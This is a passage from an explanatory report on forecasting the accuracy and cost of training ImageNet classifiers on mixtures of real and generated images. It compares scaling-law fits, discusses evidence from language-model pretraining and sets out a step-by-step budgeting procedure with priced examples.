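| 3 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.40 | +0.36 |
| 5 | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.37 | −0.52 |
| 7 | −0.86 | −1.11 | −0.82 | −1.67 |
| 9 | −1.09 | −1.35 | −1.11 | −2.69 |

The formula gets the general shape of the curve right, and for the 256-pixel images it stays within 0.3 points of the measured accuracy throughout. But it underestimates the loss of accuracy at 12 million total images. For the 256-pixel images, it predicts a loss about 0.9 times as large as the gain at a one-to-one ratio of generated to real images, while the measured loss is 1.1 times as large. For the 1024-pixel images, it predicts about 0.6 times, while the measured figure is 1.6. It also predicts that the 1024-pixel curve is levelling off by that point, but accuracy was still falling quickly.

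The fitted values show where the 1024-pixel forecast goes wrong. V should be the same for both curves because both experiments used the same photographs, but it is 7.0 points for one and 9.3 for the other. B should equal the accuracy lost by training on generated images instead of the same number of photographs. For the 256-pixel images, the formula gives 9.1 points and the classification accuracy scores give 8.1, which is close given that the training recipes differed. For the 1024-pixel images, the formula gives 11.7 and the scores give 3.9. Something other than the gap this simple model describes must have hurt those mixtures, perhaps a flaw in the enlarged images or the unknown training schedule.

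So far, the formula's predictions have relied on the known break-even point. A stricter test uses only the results a buyer would have had after the first two mixtures, with one and two generated images per photograph. The table shows the predictions for 12 million total images from each of the three shapes, fitted to the baseline and those two mixtures.

| Shape | 256 pixels | 1024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
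| Power law | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Power law with a floor | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Pooled mixture | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Measured | 75.0% | 73.7% |

Only the pooled-mixture formula predicts a result below the 76.39% baseline. It puts the break-even point at about 4.4 generated images per photograph for both curves, which is later than the measured 3.3 and 3.9. The estimates are also sensitive to the baseline, and shifting it by its uncertainty of 0.21 points moves the 256-pixel estimate to as low as 3.7 or as high as 5.4. Two mixtures were enough to show that ten times the data would do worse than the baseline, but not to locate the break-even point precisely.

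### What breaks an extrapolation

A curve can bend beyond the largest pilot run without warning, as Fan and colleagues' did after 4 million generated images.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) derive two such bends for mixtures with a fixed share of real data in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*. They assume that real data include a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, and that the generator produces only the K most common kinds. If the frequency of the i-th most common kind falls as 1/i^b, the first bend comes at around K^b examples, when the model has seen the common kinds. Progress then nearly stops until the total reaches about K^b divided by the real share, when there are enough real examples of the rare kinds. With K = 1,000, b = 1.5 and a real share of 10%, the bends would come at around 32,000 and 320,000 examples. In pilot runs of up to 100,000 examples, error would seem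 to have reached a floor, but it would start falling again at around 320,000.

The same calculation shows that adding generated images to a fixed set of photographs can't bring the second bend closer. The bend arrives only when the total number of images multiplied by the real share reaches about K^b, and that product is the number of photographs.

Generated images help more when photographs are scarce, so a pilot run that uses fewer photographs to save compute could show steady gains even where performance would decline with the full set. Pilot runs should therefore keep all the photographs and vary only the number of generated images.

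A fitted curve also applies only to the generator, prompt style, guidance scale, training schedule and share of generated images per batch used to produce it. Small trials can rank these options in the wrong order, as they did for Fan and colleagues' template prompts.

Variation between training runs makes small gains hard to detect. If repeated runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.16 points, so a gain of 0.3 points is hard to distinguish from zero. Many of the gains on full ImageNet with strong classifiers are about that size.

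### How language-model forecasts compare

Forecasts for language models have been more accurate, under easier conditions. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of 1-billion-weight models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with a separate fit for each mixture of web text and synthetic text. For six of the mixtures, the researchers then trained on 200 billion tokens, and the predictions missed the measured loss by 0.41% on average. A similar fit across model sizes used models of up to 2 billion weights and missed the measured loss at 3 billion weights by 0.30%.

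Image studies lack this kind of check. But the check covers only one doubling, and the same fits then supply forecasts up to 8 trillion tokens, 80 times as many as in the data behind them. Each curve also holds the synthetic share constant while real and synthetic text grow together. The number of photographs in ImageNet is fixed, so each addition of generated images changes the share, and a smooth curve for a constant share is little help in predicting the result.

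The best synthetic share also changed with scale. In about 400 further runs, the researchers compared ten synthetic shares at different model sizes and amounts of text. For web text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbook-style text, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens, so someone who stopped a pilot run at 10 billion would have rejected it.

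A single scaling law covering all mixtures would avoid a separate fit for each. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that predicts loss from the model's size, the number of tokens and the weight of each source, and uses it to choose the weights. An equivalent law for image classifiers would have to include the number of distinct generated images separately from the number of samples seen, because image training repeats its data many times.

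### A budgeting procedure

These results suggest generating images in small batches and never trusting a forecast far beyond the last measurement. Someone with all of ImageNet could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the generator, prompts, filter, classifier, batch share and total samples seen. Choose the smallest gain worth paying for, such as 0.3 points.
2. Train three times on photographs alone, for the full number of samples. This gives the baseline and the noise.
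3. Generate one image for every four photographs, then one for every two, keeping the earlier images in the larger set so that each is paid for once. Train three times on each mixture.
4. Train once on generated images alone to get a direct estimate of B.
5. Fit both a power law with a floor and the pooled-mixture formula, and forecast the accuracy at one generated image per photograph.
6. Generate that larger set and train on it without changing the fits. If a forecast misses by more than the noise, drop that shape or refit it, and forecast only the next doubling.
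7. Stop when the surviving forecasts put the gain from the next doubling below the chosen minimum, or when a doubling has lowered accuracy by more than the noise.
8. Test the chosen mixture once on photographs that played no part in these decisions, such as ImageNet-V2.

If training uses balanced batches or a tuned weight, step 5 should use Jain and colleagues' law instead of the pooled formula. In these cases, accuracy is more likely to level off than to fall, so buying too many images wastes money but probably does little harm to the classifier.

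The benefit of spending more on generated data can level off very early. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic examples, at equal cost, for teaching language models which responses people prefer. On one of their two tasks, they estimated that a human example cost $1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. At $1,000, one model's responses beat a reference answer 79% of the time, down from 88% at a smaller budget. Human data became competitive on that task at a budget of about $13,000.

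They also found an easily measured warning sign: the share of responses that broke off mid-sentence rose when quality fell. They recommend using it only as a prompt to run a full evaluation, because quality can also change while the share stays flat. Image-quality scores such as FID should likewise serve only as a prompt for full evaluation, and the stopping rule should use accuracy on real photographs.

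### A priced example

*Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* reports a 2025 cost of $68 for 3,600 pictures of pipette tips, generated in about half an hour with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a commercial Google model. The team kept 3,022 of them after filtering with a classifier and a quality check, with people looking at a small sample. The cost was therefore 1.9 cents per image generated and 2.25 cents per image kept. A stricter filter would raise the cost per image kept, to 3.8 cents if only half the images passed.

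The next table covers the 256-pixel Imagen mixtures and assumes that generated images of that quality cost 2.25 cents each. The formula's gains use the values fitted above.

| Generated images kept | Cost | Gain, formula | Gain, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $6,750 | +1.0 | – |
| 600,000 | $13,500 | +1.3 | – |
| 1.2 million | $27,000 | +1.2 | +1.22 |
| 2.4 million | $54,000 | +0.6 | +0.77 |
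| 10.8 million | $243,000 | −1.1 | −1.35 |

If the two pilot mixtures came out as the formula predicts, a simple power law through the baseline and the 600,000-image result would predict a gain of about 2.2 points at 1.2 million images, while the pooled formula would predict 1.2. The held-out run would cost an extra $13,500 and show which forecast to trust before anyone spent $243,000 on what could be a worse classifier.

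Training is the smaller expense at this price. Huang, Liu and colleagues needed 9.6 GPU-days to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, or about $460 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The procedure needs 13 runs up to the held-out one, for a total of about $6,000. Generating images on rented hardware can also be far cheaper than buying them. In the same experiment, generating 130,000 Stable Diffusion images took 4.5 GPU-days. At the same hourly rate, that is about 0.17 cents per image before filtering, or about $2,000 for 1.2 million.

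Whether to buy generated images depends on the price of photographs. Suppose three people vote on each photograph, as in a simplified version of ImageNet's labelling, and each spends five seconds at a wage of $15 an hour. Labelling then costs 6.25 cents per photograph, excluding the cost of finding it. Under the averaging model, with V at 7.0 points, about 280,000 new photographs would give the same 1.3-point gain as 600,000 generated images. Labelling those photographs would cost about $17,400. The generated images would cost $13,500 at the commercial price, or about $1,000 if made on rented hardware without filtering.

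For a gain of that size, generated images are cheaper unless labelled photographs cost less than 4.8 cents each. That break-even price is much lower if the buyer runs the generator. The model predicts that twice the gain would require about 730,000 new photographs, which would cost roughly $45,000. Pooling any number of these generated images with the real ones would not achieve it, because the predicted gain peaks at 1.3 points.
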